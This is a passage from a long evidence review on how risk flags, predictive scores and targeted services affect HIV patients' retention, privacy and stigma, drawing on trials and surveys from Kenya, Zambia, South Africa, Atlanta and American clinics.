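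The trial found no effect on viral suppression. Sikombe and colleagues counted treatment as successful if a patient had fewer than 400 copies of the virus per millilitre or, where there was no test result, if there was other evidence that they were in care and on ART. The success rate was 83.7% under usual care and 83.8% with the programme. But this part of the study included only 933 people, and the result is compatible with anything from a fall of 5.4 percentage points to a rise of 7.2. Even if every extra patient who stayed in care had reached viral suppression, the rise would have been only about six points, which is within that range. The trial is therefore good evidence that staff behaviour affects attendance, but only weak evidence about whether it affects health.

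None of these clinics used risk flags, and the programme aimed to improve how staff treated everyone, so it doesn't show that flags make nurses unkind, but it does allow a rough estimate of the harm if they do. If missed visits fell only because fewer visits were poor, a 17-point fall in poor visits led to a 4-point fall in missed ones, or about one fewer missed visit for every four poor visits prevented. At that rate, if flags led nurses to treat 100 more patients badly, about 25 more would be over a month late for their next appointment. The true number is probably lower, because the training may also have improved visits that no one would have rated as poor.

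The programme's prizes cost little, but it needed regular coaching, and nobody knows how long the effect would last without that coaching. *Effectiveness and Implementation Outcomes of a Co-Designed, Person-Centred Care Model* (Ukoaka, Ismael and colleagues, 2026) describes a second stepped-wedge trial, which tested similar training and feedback in Nigeria and measured viral suppression and retention at six months. The trial had only two sites, so anything else that changed at one of them around the start date could be mistaken for an effect of the training.

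### What a label does on its own

A flag might affect a patient even if staff behave as before. If she learns that the clinic rates her as high risk, she may start to see herself as someone who fails at treatment, which would be a form of internalised stigma. Or the news may prompt her to set an alarm for her medication and ask her sister to remind her.

Researchers can look for such effects by comparing people just above and just below a threshold. People whose blood sugar is just above the cutoff for diabetes are almost the same as people just below it, but only the first group is diagnosed. If the two groups then behave differently, the diagnosis is the likely cause. The same method would work for risk flags. If a clinic flags everyone with a predicted risk of at least 30%, patients at 30.1% and 29.9% would be almost equally likely to miss a visit if neither were flagged, so any jump in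 missed visits at 30% would be an effect of flagging.

The effect of a label on patients is hard to measure because the label usually comes with extra care. A diabetes diagnosis, for example, usually brings advice and sometimes medicine. In Kenya, patients just inside the high-risk band should get more treatment education than those just below it, so comparing the two groups would measure the combined effect of the label and the extra sessions. To isolate the label's effect, researchers would have to find a clinic where staff offer both groups the same care, or tell a random half of patients which band they are in. A threshold comparison also applies only to people near the cut-off, and a patient with a predicted risk of 70% might react quite differently to being told.

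### What people in Atlanta thought of a risk model

In the Chicago survey, HIV staff guessed that patients would worry about bias and privacy. In *"Used Right, It Can Save Lives"*, presented at the AIDS 2026 conference, Patino-Mateus, Quiroga-Gutierrez and colleagues (2026) asked members of the public directly, through hour-long interviews with 20 LGBTQ+ people in Atlanta. Eight had HIV, eight did not and four didn't know their status. The interviews were about a model that the researchers hope to use for prevention. It would use clinical records and public health data on sexually transmitted infections to flag people at higher risk of getting HIV.

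Participants thought such a model could help decide where to spend money, whom to reach and what to teach. They feared that someone might misuse the data, and that a model aimed at vulnerable groups would add to stigma and existing inequality. They also doubted whether the training data would represent everyone fairly. Six were very concerned about the use of infection data in such models, five were somewhat concerned, and nine had little or no concern.

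In return for their support, they wanted strong privacy protection, openness about how the model worked, and data with names removed. They also considered it essential that the model lead to real prevention and care services. Removing names can conflict with providing those services. A health department can use anonymous data to decide which district needs a testing van, but it has to know who a person is to phone them.

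Participants were giving opinions on a tool they had just seen in a video, not describing experiences of being flagged. Most were aged 25 to 34 and 12 were very familiar with AI, so they may not be typical even of the communities the researchers wanted to reach. Reactions may also differ between prevention and treatment. Someone without HIV may be alarmed to get a call based on an infection they had two years ago, whereas a patient on ART already expects her clinic to know when she last came. She may worry less about the clinic having the data than about what the nurse concludes from it.

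### When a flag feels like care

A flag could also build trust by prompting a call before a patient misses a visit. A tracing call comes after a missed visit, when she may already expect a scolding. If the nurse calls earlier, asks whether she can make her appointment, and offers another day if she can't, the patient doesn't need to know or care that a model flagged her.

Stay Connected for Your Health, an American programme described on the HIV resource website TargetHIV, provides some support for this view. Its retention specialists kept in touch with patients and taught them basic skills, and the evaluation suggested that the personal connection may have done more to keep people in care than the skills training. But people with substance use disorders or other unmet needs benefited less. The women in Cape Town had many such needs, so they might welcome a friendly call but still need other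 help, such as bus fare.

The services a clinic offers may affect patients' trust as much as how its staff behave. *Hearing the Voice of the People* (Ramotsababa, Gaolathe and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 500 patients at ten HIV clinics in Botswana. Five of the clinics had added treatment for high blood pressure as part of a randomised trial. At those five, 90.5% of patients trusted their provider's skills and abilities, compared with 70.3% at the others. Patients there also gave higher ratings for respect and communication, but not for waiting times. The researchers surveyed a convenience sample only once, so some of the gap may have existed before the trial. Still, the result fits what people in Atlanta asked for, a model that leads to something useful.

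The benefit could disappear if the nurse begins the call by mentioning the patient's history of lateness. Most flagged patients have one, and a few such calls would be enough to confirm the fear that clinics will use scores to pick out "bad patients". Even a kind call may feel like surveillance to someone who wants less contact with the clinic. None of the trials of phone calls to flagged patients measured trust, so the better attendance they found doesn't show which of these reactions was more common.

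### Telling patients their score

A clinic could avoid some of this guesswork by showing patients their scores. A patient who knows why the nurse is asking questions can correct a mistake. For example, the man who missed visits while working away from home could explain that he now has a job near the clinic.

The wording would matter, because "You are at high risk of defaulting" sounds like a verdict on the patient. For someone in the red group of the South African model, a nurse could say that after 100 visits like this one, about 26 patients come back more than 28 days late and 74 do not, and then ask what might get in the way. This is more accurate and shows the patient that most people in her position don't return that late. It is unknown whether this wording would improve attendance. Some patients might take it as a useful warning, and others as proof that the nurse had already judged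 them.

Self-assessment gives patients a larger part because they answer questions about their circumstances and say what might keep them away from the clinic, instead of hearing what a model predicted from their records. Boston University's *Behavioral Risk Identification and Decision Guidance for HIV Engagement* (BRIDGE) is a study of this approach in South African primary care clinics. It began in March 2026, with an enrolment of 15,270 people, and focuses on the first six months after someone starts or restarts ART, when the risk of leaving care is highest.

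During a consultation, patients and staff use the self-assessment to identify what could lead the patient to leave care. A menu then matches these difficulties with the available support, and the patient chooses what she thinks would help most. The toolkit also has a "roadmap" that explains the treatment schedule, an AI coach on WhatsApp, and two guides for staff, one on treatment guidelines and one on tracing. Retain6, the research project behind the study, published the menu in September 2026 as "There Are Options to Support You". The title avoids the word "risk", which some participants in the project's 2023 workshop disliked.

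The choice between a red flag and a menu of options matters because staff and patients may want different things. The title of a 2026 conference abstract by Morgan and colleagues, listed by Retain6, reports that South African providers prefer frequent contact to less intensive care for keeping patients from leaving early. A patient who loses a day's wages at every visit may prefer less intensive care. A red flag gives the nurse a reason to insist on frequent visits, but a patient choosing from a menu can explain why those visits would make things harder.

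Self-assessment probably won't predict much better than clinic records, since patients' answers about their lives added little to predictions in the two South African trials. Its main use is to show what kind of help a patient needs, which a score can't do. But it depends on honest answers, and the women in Cape Town who gave away their missed pills did so to hide that they had missed them. In a clinic where staff scold patients, people may give whichever answers keep them out of trouble, and the nurse will learn least about those who most need help.

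The BRIDGE study can't measure the effect of self-assessment by itself, because it is observational and everyone who seeks the relevant care at a participating clinic is exposed to the whole toolkit. If more patients attend their next visit, which is the main early outcome, the reason could be the self-assessment, the WhatsApp coach or something unrelated. Retain6 issued a report in October 2026 on how the tools were designed and introduced and how people responded to them. The study also provides for interviews with up to 180 patients and 90 staff, which could reveal whether patients felt able to answer the self-assessment truthfully. The interviewed patients must be reachable by phone, so the study is likely to miss many who stopped trusting the clinic and left.

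## How selecting people for services can expose them

Suppose the nurse responds to the 23-year-old woman's red flag by asking in a friendly way what made her late and arranging for a health worker to bring her medicine to her home. The clinic sends the worker's motorbike only to people with HIV, so neighbours who recognise it guess that she has HIV. She has lost her privacy even though everyone at the clinic behaved well.

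What onlookers can infer about a person who gets a service depends on who else gets it. In Kisumu County in Kenya, 175 in every 1,000 people have HIV. If the motorbike visits only those 175, a neighbour who sees a visit can be certain that the person visited has HIV. If it also visits 175 people who have other illnesses but not HIV, the chance falls to 50%. If it visits all 1,000, seeing a visit doesn't help the neighbour work out who has HIV, because the chance is 17.5% for everyone.

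Flags can increase this kind of exposure through the services they prompt. Kenya's package for high-risk patients, for example, can include community delivery of medicine, which neighbours are much more likely to notice than four clinic visits a year.

### Cards, queues and conversations

For *"Being seen" at the clinic* (2019), Bond, Nomsenge and colleagues interviewed 114 health workers at clinics in Zambia and South Africa, 37 of whom said they had HIV. In South Africa, patients with HIV carried green clinic cards, which some of them hid. In Zambia, 11 of the 14 clinics treated HIV in a separate building. Some newly diagnosed Zambians folded up their coloured referral slips so that nobody would recognise them. The sound of medicine boxes in a bag could also reveal that a patient had HIV, and staff found empty bottles that patients had thrown out before going home.

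In Haiti, managers at 46% of clinics said they separated patients with HIV from others in some way, according to *Drivers of HIV treatment interruption*. Patients there complained about markers such as special benches and coloured appointment cards.

Staff can also reveal patients' HIV status by helping them. A lay worker quoted in *Lay health worker experiences administering a multi-level combination intervention* wore a uniform with writing on the back, so people who saw her enter a room could guess something about the patient inside. In Malawi, nurses walked newly diagnosed women to the HIV clinic to collect their medicine, and people on the benches outside could guess why (*I do all I can but I still fail them*). In *Barriers to adherence to antiretroviral treatment in a regional hospital in Vredenburg*, a 60-year-old South African woman said that people assumed anyone who talked with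 an HIV worker for a long time had HIV. Some patients missed appointments or stopped coming because they feared being recognised. A long, sympathetic conversation might help keep a flagged patient in treatment, but it might drive her away if it happens in a corridor where others can see.

Phone calls are harder for neighbours to notice, but a relative may share the phone or overhear the call. Kenyan clinics ask patients to agree to text reminders. Patients had agreed for 82% of 2.24 million appointments between October 2023 and July 2024, according to a performance evaluation by KeHMIS III (2026), the project that maintains much of Kenya's HIV record software. The evaluation doesn't include reasons for the other 18%, but some of those patients may have had no phone, and others may have worried about who would read the message.

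Separate clinics can also protect people, so treating everyone together has drawbacks. Health workers told Bond and colleagues that patients often felt comfortable inside the HIV building, where they were out of sight and among people in the same position. Shared waiting areas made it harder to tell who had HIV, but other patients and staff there were more likely to gossip.

Zakumumpa, Rujumba and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the persistence of vertical (stand-alone) HIV clinics in the health system*, heard similar views in Uganda. Six of the 16 facilities they studied had started with shared services, but some staff feared infection and served patients with HIV last, which revealed those patients' status. When one hospital opened an HIV clinic in a hidden part of its grounds, people "flocked in". The study covered only facilities that had kept separate clinics, so it could not describe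 places where sharing worked well. Still, it suggests that a separate clinic with a discreet entrance may reveal less than a shared waiting room where staff treat some patients differently.

### What patients chose in Kisumu

In *Effectiveness and experiences with differentiated service delivery of HIV care*, Odhiambo, Mando and colleagues (2025) studied 14 public clinics in Kisumu between 2014 and 2021. From 2017, the clinics let patients who were doing well collect three months of medicine at a time and see a clinician every six months. These patients could use a "fast track" at the clinic or join a group that met either there or in the community.

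Of 15,747 eligible patients, 11,402 chose one of the new options. About 97% of them used the fast track, and 2% joined a community group. These figures somewhat overstate the preference for the fast track, because only eight of the 14 clinics had community groups. But in group discussions in August 2020, patients and staff also favoured the clinic, mainly because it was more private. One health worker said that an envelope and a government motorbike were enough to show that someone was on ART. Another mentioned see-through medicine containers and groups that met in the open.

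Patients also valued going to the clinic less often. One said neighbours used to notice the monthly trips but had since forgotten about them. If a nurse responds to a flag by moving a patient from quarterly to monthly visits, the patient's neighbours have 12 chances a year to notice the trips instead of four.

The study is weaker evidence about patients who would get a flag, because everyone eligible was already doing well. The researchers also didn't interview the 28% who turned down the new options and tended to be younger. A patient who lives far from the clinic might accept some risk of exposure to save the bus fare. After a year, 99.2% of patients using the new options were still in care, compared with 98.3% of those who kept the old schedule, so the choice of service made little visible difference to retention in this group.

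### PrEP and the "high-risk" label

Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) is medicine that people without HIV take to prevent infection. Being selected for it can expose a person in two ways.

People who see someone using PrEP may think that person already has HIV, especially where clinics provide PrEP and HIV treatment in the same building. In Tanzania, a 23-year-old woman said friends had photographed her PrEP container and told people she had HIV (*They are not HIV treatments drugs; they are preventive drugs (PrEP)*).

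People who know what PrEP is may instead draw conclusions about the user's sex life. *Understanding PrEP Acceptability Among Priority Populations* describes potential users in Uganda who knew that only high-risk groups could get it. Some men who had sex with men said they would refuse it to keep their sexuality private, and sex workers had similar fears. In *Whatever is in the ARVs, is Also in the PrEP*, a South African study about sex workers, all but one participant agreed that marketing PrEP to high-risk groups was stigmatising. A participant in Vietnam said he would be suspicious of a partner who took it, because someone not at risk would have no reason to (*A qualitative assessment in acceptability and barriers to use pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP)*). In *Strategies to improve PrEP uptake*, West African men described moving the pills into other containers.

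Researchers who had recruited women for trials in Africa agreed that PrEP messages should never contain the words "risk" or "high risk" (*Reaching at-risk women for PrEP delivery*). The label may most discourage the people it is meant to reach. Northwestern University describes research on PrEP stigma in which people who believed their own behaviour put them at risk expected the most stigma.

Most of this evidence comes from interviews and group discussions, which show that the label deters some people but not how many. In *Oral abstracts of the 10th IAS Conference on HIV Science* (2019), Were, Atkins and colleagues collected the views of 222 people during Kenya's national expansion of PrEP and concluded that stigma reduced uptake, but did not measure by how much. Some of the stigma would remain without targeting, since neighbours could still mistake the pills for HIV treatment.

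### Who started PrEP in Kenya and Uganda

In 2016 and 2017, staff of the SEARCH study tested more than 70,000 residents aged 15 and over for HIV in 16 rural communities in Kenya and Uganda (Koss, Charlebois and colleagues, 2020, *Uptake, engagement, and adherence to pre-exposure prophylaxis offered after population HIV testing*). They offered pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) to people who tested negative if they had a partner with HIV, if a risk score flagged them, or if they considered themselves at risk. The score used details such as age, marital status, occupation and alcohol use, but not sexual behaviour. At health fairs, staff wrote "at risk" or "not at risk" on a paper card, which the person carried to a counsellor.

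Of the 7,256 people whom the score flagged, 17% started PrEP within 90 days, compared with 45% of the 7,581 who considered themselves at risk. The two groups overlap, and 3,374 of the 3,489 people who started PrEP considered themselves at risk. This suggests that the gap reflects people's own view of their risk rather than the flag putting them off.

| People whom the score flagged | Number | Started PrEP |
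|---|---|---|
| Considered themselves at risk | 2,316 | At least 1,111 (48%) |
| Did not consider themselves at risk | 4,940 | At most 115 (2%) |

Among people who thought they were at risk, those who were flagged were about as likely to start PrEP as those who weren't. The flag apparently didn't deter them, but it led hardly anyone else to start PrEP. The score may have had a larger effect than the table suggests, because the counselling that followed a flag could have changed some people's minds about their risk. Staff may also have recorded people as considering themselves at risk because they asked for PrEP.

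These results support offering PrEP to everyone who asks. People also seemed to use it when they thought they needed it. After 72 weeks, only a third of those who had started PrEP collected a refill, but 89% to 93% of participants who said at a visit that they were currently at risk did so. However, hair samples from people who said they were taking the pills showed that a third had taken fewer than four doses a week.

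If people have to prove they are at risk of HIV to get pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), some who are at risk will not get it. *Gaps in Effective HIV Pre-exposure Prophylaxis Screening and Uptake Among Fishermen* found that clinics in Kenya turned away 38.6% of the men whose answers to a community survey had shown they were at risk. Some may have been less frank with clinic staff than with the survey team. A decision aid described in Rutgers University's *Researchers Develop an HIV-Prevention Guide Without the Stigma of Asking About Risk* avoids this problem by helping people choose between daily pills and an injection every two months without asking why they want protection. The pilot at three clinics tested patients' reactions but did not test whether more people at risk started PrEP.

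### What targeting saves and whom it misses

The argument for targeting PrEP is that most people would never catch HIV even without it, so giving it to everyone prevents few infections for its cost. *Machine Learning to Identify Persons at High-Risk of Human Immunodeficiency Virus Acquisition* (Balzer, Havlir and colleagues, 2020) tested this kind of score on 75,558 people in the SEARCH communities. Of these, 519 became infected, a rate of about 310 per 100,000 people a year. The table applies the results to a population of 100,000 and assumes that everyone selected takes PrEP for a year and that it always works.

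| Who gets PrEP | People | Infections prevented | Infections missed | People treated per infection prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100,000 | 310 | 0 | 323 |
| Anyone in a known risk group | 42,000 | 180 | 130 | 233 |
| Highest 45% of scores | 45,000 | 242 | 68 | 186 |
| Highest 18% of scores | 18,000 | 155 | 155 | 116 |

The machine-learning score was clearly better than selecting people by known risk group, such as young women, people who drank alcohol, and people whose spouses had HIV. Giving PrEP only to the 18% of people with the highest scores would cover almost three times as many potential infections per recipient as giving it to everyone, but it would miss half of all later infections. Flagging 45% of the population would still miss 22% of them.

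Low uptake could matter more than these misses. If only 17% of the 18,000 people took PrEP, as in SEARCH, and their risk was typical of the group, the programme would prevent about 26 of the 310 infections.

*Analytical and numerical methods for spillover effects in prioritized PrEP* (2025) adds another reason to target PrEP at groups at higher risk. In its simulations, giving these groups PrEP also protected others, because fewer people could pass on the virus, while giving it to heterosexual women at lower risk barely reduced infections. But the simulations assign PrEP to a fixed number of people in each group, so they don't account for the possibility that being labeled as higher risk discourages people from taking it.

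Scores also tend to predict less accurately in new populations. In *Risk scores for predicting HIV incidence among adult heterosexual populations*, Jia, Eilerts and colleagues (2022) reviewed 14 African scores, whose AUCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 on the data used to develop them. Several studies tested one of these scores, VOICE, elsewhere, and its AUC fell from 0.69 to 0.63. The reviewers concluded that scores had limited use in HIV programmes.

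Official criteria can be even less accurate. *Assessment of PrEP eligibility and uptake among at-risk MSM* evaluated the Kenyan health ministry's criteria for PrEP among men who had sex with men in coastal Kenya. The criteria selected 87.6% of the men who later became infected with HIV, but also 83.4% of those who did not (a specificity of 16.6%). A clinic that offered PrEP to all of these men could skip the intrusive questions and treat only slightly more people.

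Targeting PrEP reduces the number of people who must take it to prevent one infection, but the reduction is smaller where new HIV infections are common. National infection rates in Malawi, Mozambique and Zambia in 2016 were 0.43, 0.63 and 0.57 per 100 people a year (*Estimating HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis need and impact in Malawi, Mozambique and Zambia*). At those rates, if everyone were given PrEP and used it perfectly, 159 to 233 people would have to take it for a year to prevent one infection. At a rate of 3 per 100, which the World Health Organization recommends as a threshold for prioritising PrEP, the number is 33. Jia and colleagues cite an analysis of five trials in the South African province of KwaZulu-Natal in which 88% of the women belonged to groups above that threshold, so limiting PrEP to those groups would have excluded few of the women.

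A programme can also select places instead of people. In another study from KwaZulu-Natal, a model that used only age and local levels of HIV had an AUC of 0.65 for women and 0.71 for men. Adding everything else the researchers knew about each person raised these figures only to 0.68 and 0.72. If a programme offered PrEP to every adult in a district with many infections, taking PrEP would reveal little more about a person than where they lived.

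### Choosing whom to test for HIV

Kenyan clinics have had interruptions in their HIV test supply, so they don't test everyone. A model in the electronic record helps staff decide whom to test. Its developers trained it on 167,509 earlier tests and data on HIV levels and risk factors in each region. It sorts people into four risk bands and recommends a test for everyone above the lowest band. KeHMIS III compared the bands with test results from January to July 2024.

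| Risk band | Tests | Positive | Yield | Enrolled in prevention after a negative test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 61,296 | 5,765 | 9.41% | 7.67% |
| High | 176,159 | 6,695 | 3.80% | 5.91% |
| Medium | 533,162 | 9,375 | 1.76% | 4.62% |
| Low | 707,613 | 4,835 | 0.68% | 2.88% |
| **All** | **1,478,230** | **26,670** | **1.80%** | **4.05%** |

The model clearly ranks people by risk. KeHMIS III also reports that tests based on the model had a yield, or share of positive results, of 2.53%, compared with 0.67% for tests at the discretion of staff. But this isn't a fair comparison of the model with staff judgment. The model recommends no tests in the low band, so the 707,613 tests there should all have been routine or discretionary. Only 209,171 tests in the whole dataset were routine, so at least 498,442 of the 631,018 discretionary tests (79%) must have been of people the model had rated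 low. The comparison therefore mostly repeats the finding that people in the higher bands are more likely to test positive. It doesn't show whom staff would have tested without the model, so we can't tell how many of the 16,142 infections credited to the model they would have found anyway.

Yield also leaves out infected people whom nobody tested, because it is the number of positive results divided by the number of tests. Kenyan clinics could raise their yield from 1.80% to 9.41% by testing only the highest band, but they would then find 5,765 infections and miss the other 20,905 in the table, or 78%. We know about those 20,905 only because staff also tested people in the lower bands.

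The model's reported sensitivity of 82% has the same limitation. It means that 82% of the people who tested positive were in the top three bands. About 124,000 more people had a prediction than had a test recorded in the table, and nobody knows how many of those without a recorded test had HIV. The 82% also excludes everyone who never came to a clinic.

Fewer than 8% of people in the highest risk band who tested negative enrolled in prevention services. The evaluation doesn't report whether the others declined the services, weren't offered them or didn't need them.

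### Food and money for selected patients

Some women in Cape Town missed treatment because they were hungry or couldn't afford the bus, so a clinic might reasonably respond to a flag with food or money. But such help can also expose people. *HIV-related stigma and uptake of antiretroviral treatment among incarcerated individuals* describes how some people on ART in South African prisons collected extra food on special trays outside the dining hall while everyone else queued. The food was useful, but collecting it this way showed other prisoners who had HIV. Kitchens could protect privacy by putting the extra food on ordinary trays, just as some staff in the same prison system did by handing out pills to one person at a time behind a closed door.

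People don't always feel ashamed of being selected. In Kisumu, clinics reserved the lighter schedule for patients who were doing well, and patients said they took their medicine more carefully to keep that schedule. Being selected reflected well on them and made their treatment less visible. A food parcel for patients the clinic considers unreliable would have neither advantage.

Paying bus fares only for flagged patients could also cause resentment. A woman who walks two hours to every appointment and arrives on time would get nothing, while her neighbour would get money after missing several visits. If the clinic instead paid everyone who lived beyond a certain distance, patients could see why some people got the money, and the payments wouldn't mark anyone as unreliable. But the clinic would also pay many people who would have come anyway.

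### Universal, self-selected and targeted offers

A universal offer protects privacy best, because accepting it reveals nothing about a person's health or behaviour. It makes most sense when the service is cheap or a large share of people need it, as with PrEP for women in parts of KwaZulu-Natal. The cost is harder to justify in the SEARCH communities, where 323 people would need to take PrEP for a year to prevent one infection, even with perfect use.

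Letting people select themselves costs less and lets them decide how much exposure to accept. In SEARCH, it worked better than the score at getting people to start PrEP. But it misses people who don't know they are at risk, such as a woman whose husband hasn't told her that he has HIV. It also protects privacy only if many kinds of people ask for PrEP. If only sex workers ask for it, asking reveals as much as a flag does.

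Offering a service to selected people can reach those who wouldn't think to ask for it. This is easiest to justify when the service is scarce and staff can deliver it discreetly. Even then, the people at highest risk are not always the ones the service would help most.

An HIV clinic can combine these approaches by asking all patients where they want to collect their medicine and whether staff may phone, text or visit them, then using risk scores only to decide whom to contact first. The 23-year-old woman might still be at the top of the nurse's list, but he would already know that she didn't want the motorbike sent to her.

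## Whether flags keep people in HIV treatment

AMPATH, a large HIV care programme in western Kenya, has piloted a model that predicts which patients will miss their next visit. The model flagged 12,696 people, or 27% of those it scored, and outreach workers were supposed to phone them before their appointments. They called 54% of the flagged patients and reached 64% of those. Joseph Hogan of Brown University presented the results at a conference in February 2026, and aidsmap reported them. The table shows approximate group sizes calculated from these percentages.

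| Group | People | Came back on time |
|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | 34,300 | 62% |
| Flagged, reached by phone | 4,400 | 43% |
| Flagged, called but not reached | 2,500 | 29% |
| Flagged, not called | 5,800 | 32% |

Flagged patients came back on time far less often than unflagged ones, so the model identifies people at higher risk, but it would do so even if nobody looked at the flags. Among flagged patients, those who answered a call did better than those nobody called, which suggests calls help. But staff can phone patients without a model, and a call might help unflagged patients just as much.

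To measure the effect of flagging, researchers need to compare clinics that use flags with similar clinics that don't, and the pilot's results include no clinics without flags. They also need to include unflagged patients in the comparison, because those patients may get less attention if staff spend the morning phoning flagged ones.

### Visible and hidden flags in American clinics

The Positive Pathways trial (Wohlfeiler, Weber and colleagues, 2022, *HIV retention in care*) comes closest to this comparison. It took place in 20 American clinics run by the AIDS Healthcare Foundation, a non-profit provider. Staff at ten randomly chosen clinics saw daily alerts about patients who might be dropping out of care. At the other ten, the software recorded the same alerts but hid them from staff.

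The alerts came from fixed rules, not a statistical model. The most common rule produced 44% of alerts and picked out patients who had missed two appointments and had none booked for the next two weeks. Other rules used the date of the last appointment or an old viral load above 1,000 copies. Staff could see the alerts on a phone or computer, and their job was to contact the patient and book an appointment. The researchers counted an unbroken run of alerts for one patient as a single flag. They recorded alerts from October 2020 to May 2021 and followed patients until the end of July.

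Of the 15,875 patients, 56% had at least one flag.

| | Staff saw flags | Flags hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Number of flags | 7,355 | 5,649 |
| Followed by a booked appointment | 89.5% | 86.4% |
| Followed by a visit | 75.9% | 75.2% |
| Followed by a visit within two months | 57.1% | 57.5% |

The hidden flags supply what attendance records usually lack, which is the outcome for flagged patients when nobody knows about the flag. Three-quarters of those flags were followed by a visit anyway. ("Visit" has a broad meaning here, and includes a blood test or a request for more medicine.)

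After adjusting for differences between the clinics, such as region and size, Wohlfeiler and colleagues estimated that the odds of a visit were 1.08 times as high where staff saw the flags. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, was 0.97 to 1.21. It includes 1, which would mean no effect, so the result isn't statistically significant. If 75.2% of flags are followed by a visit when staff don't see them, an odds ratio of 1.08 means about 14 extra visits for every 1,000 flags, with an interval from about 6 fewer to 34 more.

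The paper concludes that flagged patients were "marginally more likely to return", which is a generous reading. The adjusted odds ratio for visits within two months was 1.07, but before adjustment, flagged patients were very slightly less likely to return. The apparent benefit therefore depends entirely on the adjustment, and with only 20 clinics, adjusting for several differences at once can easily change a small result.

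Staff booked more appointments when they saw the flags, by about three percentage points before adjustment. An alert disappeared as soon as staff booked an appointment, whether or not the patient came. The extra bookings led to hardly any extra visits, so judging the flags by how many alerts staff cleared would overstate how well they worked.

Several things may explain the weak result. The clinics with hidden flags were already doing outreach. Each clinic's manager received a monthly list of patients who had been out of care for at least 104 days. The foundation's leaders didn't want to give up this list for the trial, so Positive Pathways tested what daily alerts add to it. Staff who received both had to work through two overlapping systems, which overwhelmed them and hurt morale. The trial also began during a wave of COVID-19, when staff were falling ill and clinics had fewer appointments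 to offer. The data feed behind the alerts then broke down for two weeks in December.

Some flags were wrong because the alerts drew on outdated records. Staff discovered that 17 flagged patients had died before the study began.

A better-run programme in a calmer year might have done more. But overworked staff, duplicate lists and outdated records are not unique to these clinics, and most HIV programmes that introduce flags will have to add them to existing tracing work. As a rough comparison, the staff training in Zambia, which involved no flags, cut seriously late visits by about four percentage points.

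Clinic staff and managers said the trial had taught them not to give up on a patient after a single call. Attendance figures may not capture this change, and perhaps it would bring people back over a period longer than ten months. The evidence for this change is thin, though, because only 15 of the 98 staff who agreed to take surveys completed any.

Wohlfeiler and colleagues also report that viral loads improved more where staff saw the flags. Among flagged patients tested at both the start and the end, the share with fewer than 50 copies/mL rose from 65% to 74% where staff saw the flags, and from 62% to 67% where they did not. But these figures leave out 41% of flagged patients in each group, because the researchers could measure the change only in people who came back. They also did not test whether the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

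How staff receive an alert may matter as much as whether they receive one. Wohlfeiler and colleagues summarise an earlier trial, the Virology Fast Track study (2012), in which every doctor had alerts about missed appointments. Some doctors saw them only in the patient's record. Others also saw them on their home page and in an email every two weeks, and could use them to book appointments. Fewer of the second group's patients had poor follow-up over six months, and those who missed an appointment got a new one sooner. This may be because a doctor has little reason to open the record of a patient who hasn't come.

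The same paper cites a 2005 review of 100 trials of decision-support software across medicine. Software that automatically prompted staff improved their performance in 73% of studies, compared with 47% for software that staff had to start themselves. The effect on patients was inconsistent. Kenya's national model may have the less effective design in two respects, because someone has to request new interruption scores and a nurse sees a patient's score on opening their record. Kenyan staff can also download a list of high-risk patients, which would help if they did so regularly.

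### Alerts after a missed visit

A trial in Siaya County, western Kenya, found a much larger effect from alerts that appeared after a patient was late. In *A clinical decision support system is associated with reduced loss to follow-up*, Oluoch, Cornet and colleagues (2021) analysed records from 5,901 patients at 13 clinics between 2012 and 2014. At all 13 clinics, the software produced a weekly list of everyone who had missed an appointment. At about half of the clinics, chosen at random, it also printed an alert for each patient who was at least a week late. Staff put the alert in the patient's paper file. It gave the date of the missed appointment and recommended a next step, such as tracing the patient.

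At the clinics with alerts, 32.8% of patients were more than 90 days late at least once, compared with 45.6% at the others. Patients who became that late at the clinics with alerts were also more likely to return to treatment (30.6% compared with 23.3%). If the alerts caused the first difference, they kept about 128 in every 1,000 patients from becoming more than 90 days late.

There are good reasons to expect a smaller effect elsewhere. Oluoch and colleagues designed the trial to test whether alerts helped staff notice failing treatment, and looked at loss to follow-up in a later analysis. They excluded nearly a third of patient records, including those of all patients with only one recorded visit. This removed people who were just passing through, but also people who started treatment and never came back. An alert could also recommend correcting the record of a patient who had died or moved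 to another clinic, which lowers the number of patients counted as lost without bringing anyone back.

The reported precision is also hard to believe. Oluoch and colleagues give an adjusted odds ratio of 0.70, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 0.77. Patients at the same clinic share staff, opening hours and road access, so 5,901 patients at 13 clinics provide less information than 5,901 patients each at a different clinic would. Yet the interval is narrower, relative to the estimate, than a simple calculation treating all patients as unrelated would give. The analysis probably doesn't allow fully for differences between clinics. With six or seven clinics in each group, one unusually good or bad clinic could account for a fair part of the difference between the groups.

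Even so, a difference of 13 percentage points is large, and Oluoch and colleagues' explanation is plausible. A weekly list can go unused, while a sheet of paper in one patient's file gives a particular person something to do. The software only had to count the days since a missed appointment, not make a prediction, so staff didn't waste effort on people who would have come on time.

The trial is therefore better evidence for prompt tracing than for predictive flags. Oluoch and colleagues calculated that similar alerts could keep up to 128,000 people across Kenya from being lost to follow-up. But as they point out, Kenyan clinics have since improved tracing by mobile phone and begun giving many patients several months of medicine at once, so alerts would probably add less now.

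### Matching care to risk

Another way to use a risk score is to decide how much care each patient gets. Kohler, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Data-informed Stepped Care (DiSC) to improve adolescent and young adult HIV care*, tested this at 24 Kenyan clinics with patients aged 10 to 24. At half of the clinics, staff used a ten-item tool at every visit to place each patient in one of four steps:

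| Step | Who qualified | Care | Share at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On treatment for a year, virus suppressed, no recent serious infection | Longer gaps between visits, quick medicine pick-up | 65% |
| 2 | Anyone else without the problems below, or who preferred standard care | Standard visits, support groups | 14% |
| 3 | Signs of depression, or a missed visit in the past six months | Counselling | 11% |
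| 4 | Virus not suppressed | Case manager, help with transport, home visits | 10% |

The other 12 clinics carried on as usual. Over a year, the 1,906 patients in the analysis were more than 30 days late for 8.5% of appointments at the clinics with the tool and 8.3% at the others (adjusted risk ratio 1.04, confidence interval 0.89 to 1.20). About the same share of patients left care in each group. A smaller share of viral load tests showed unsuppressed virus at the clinics with the tool (7.7% compared with 9.7%), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

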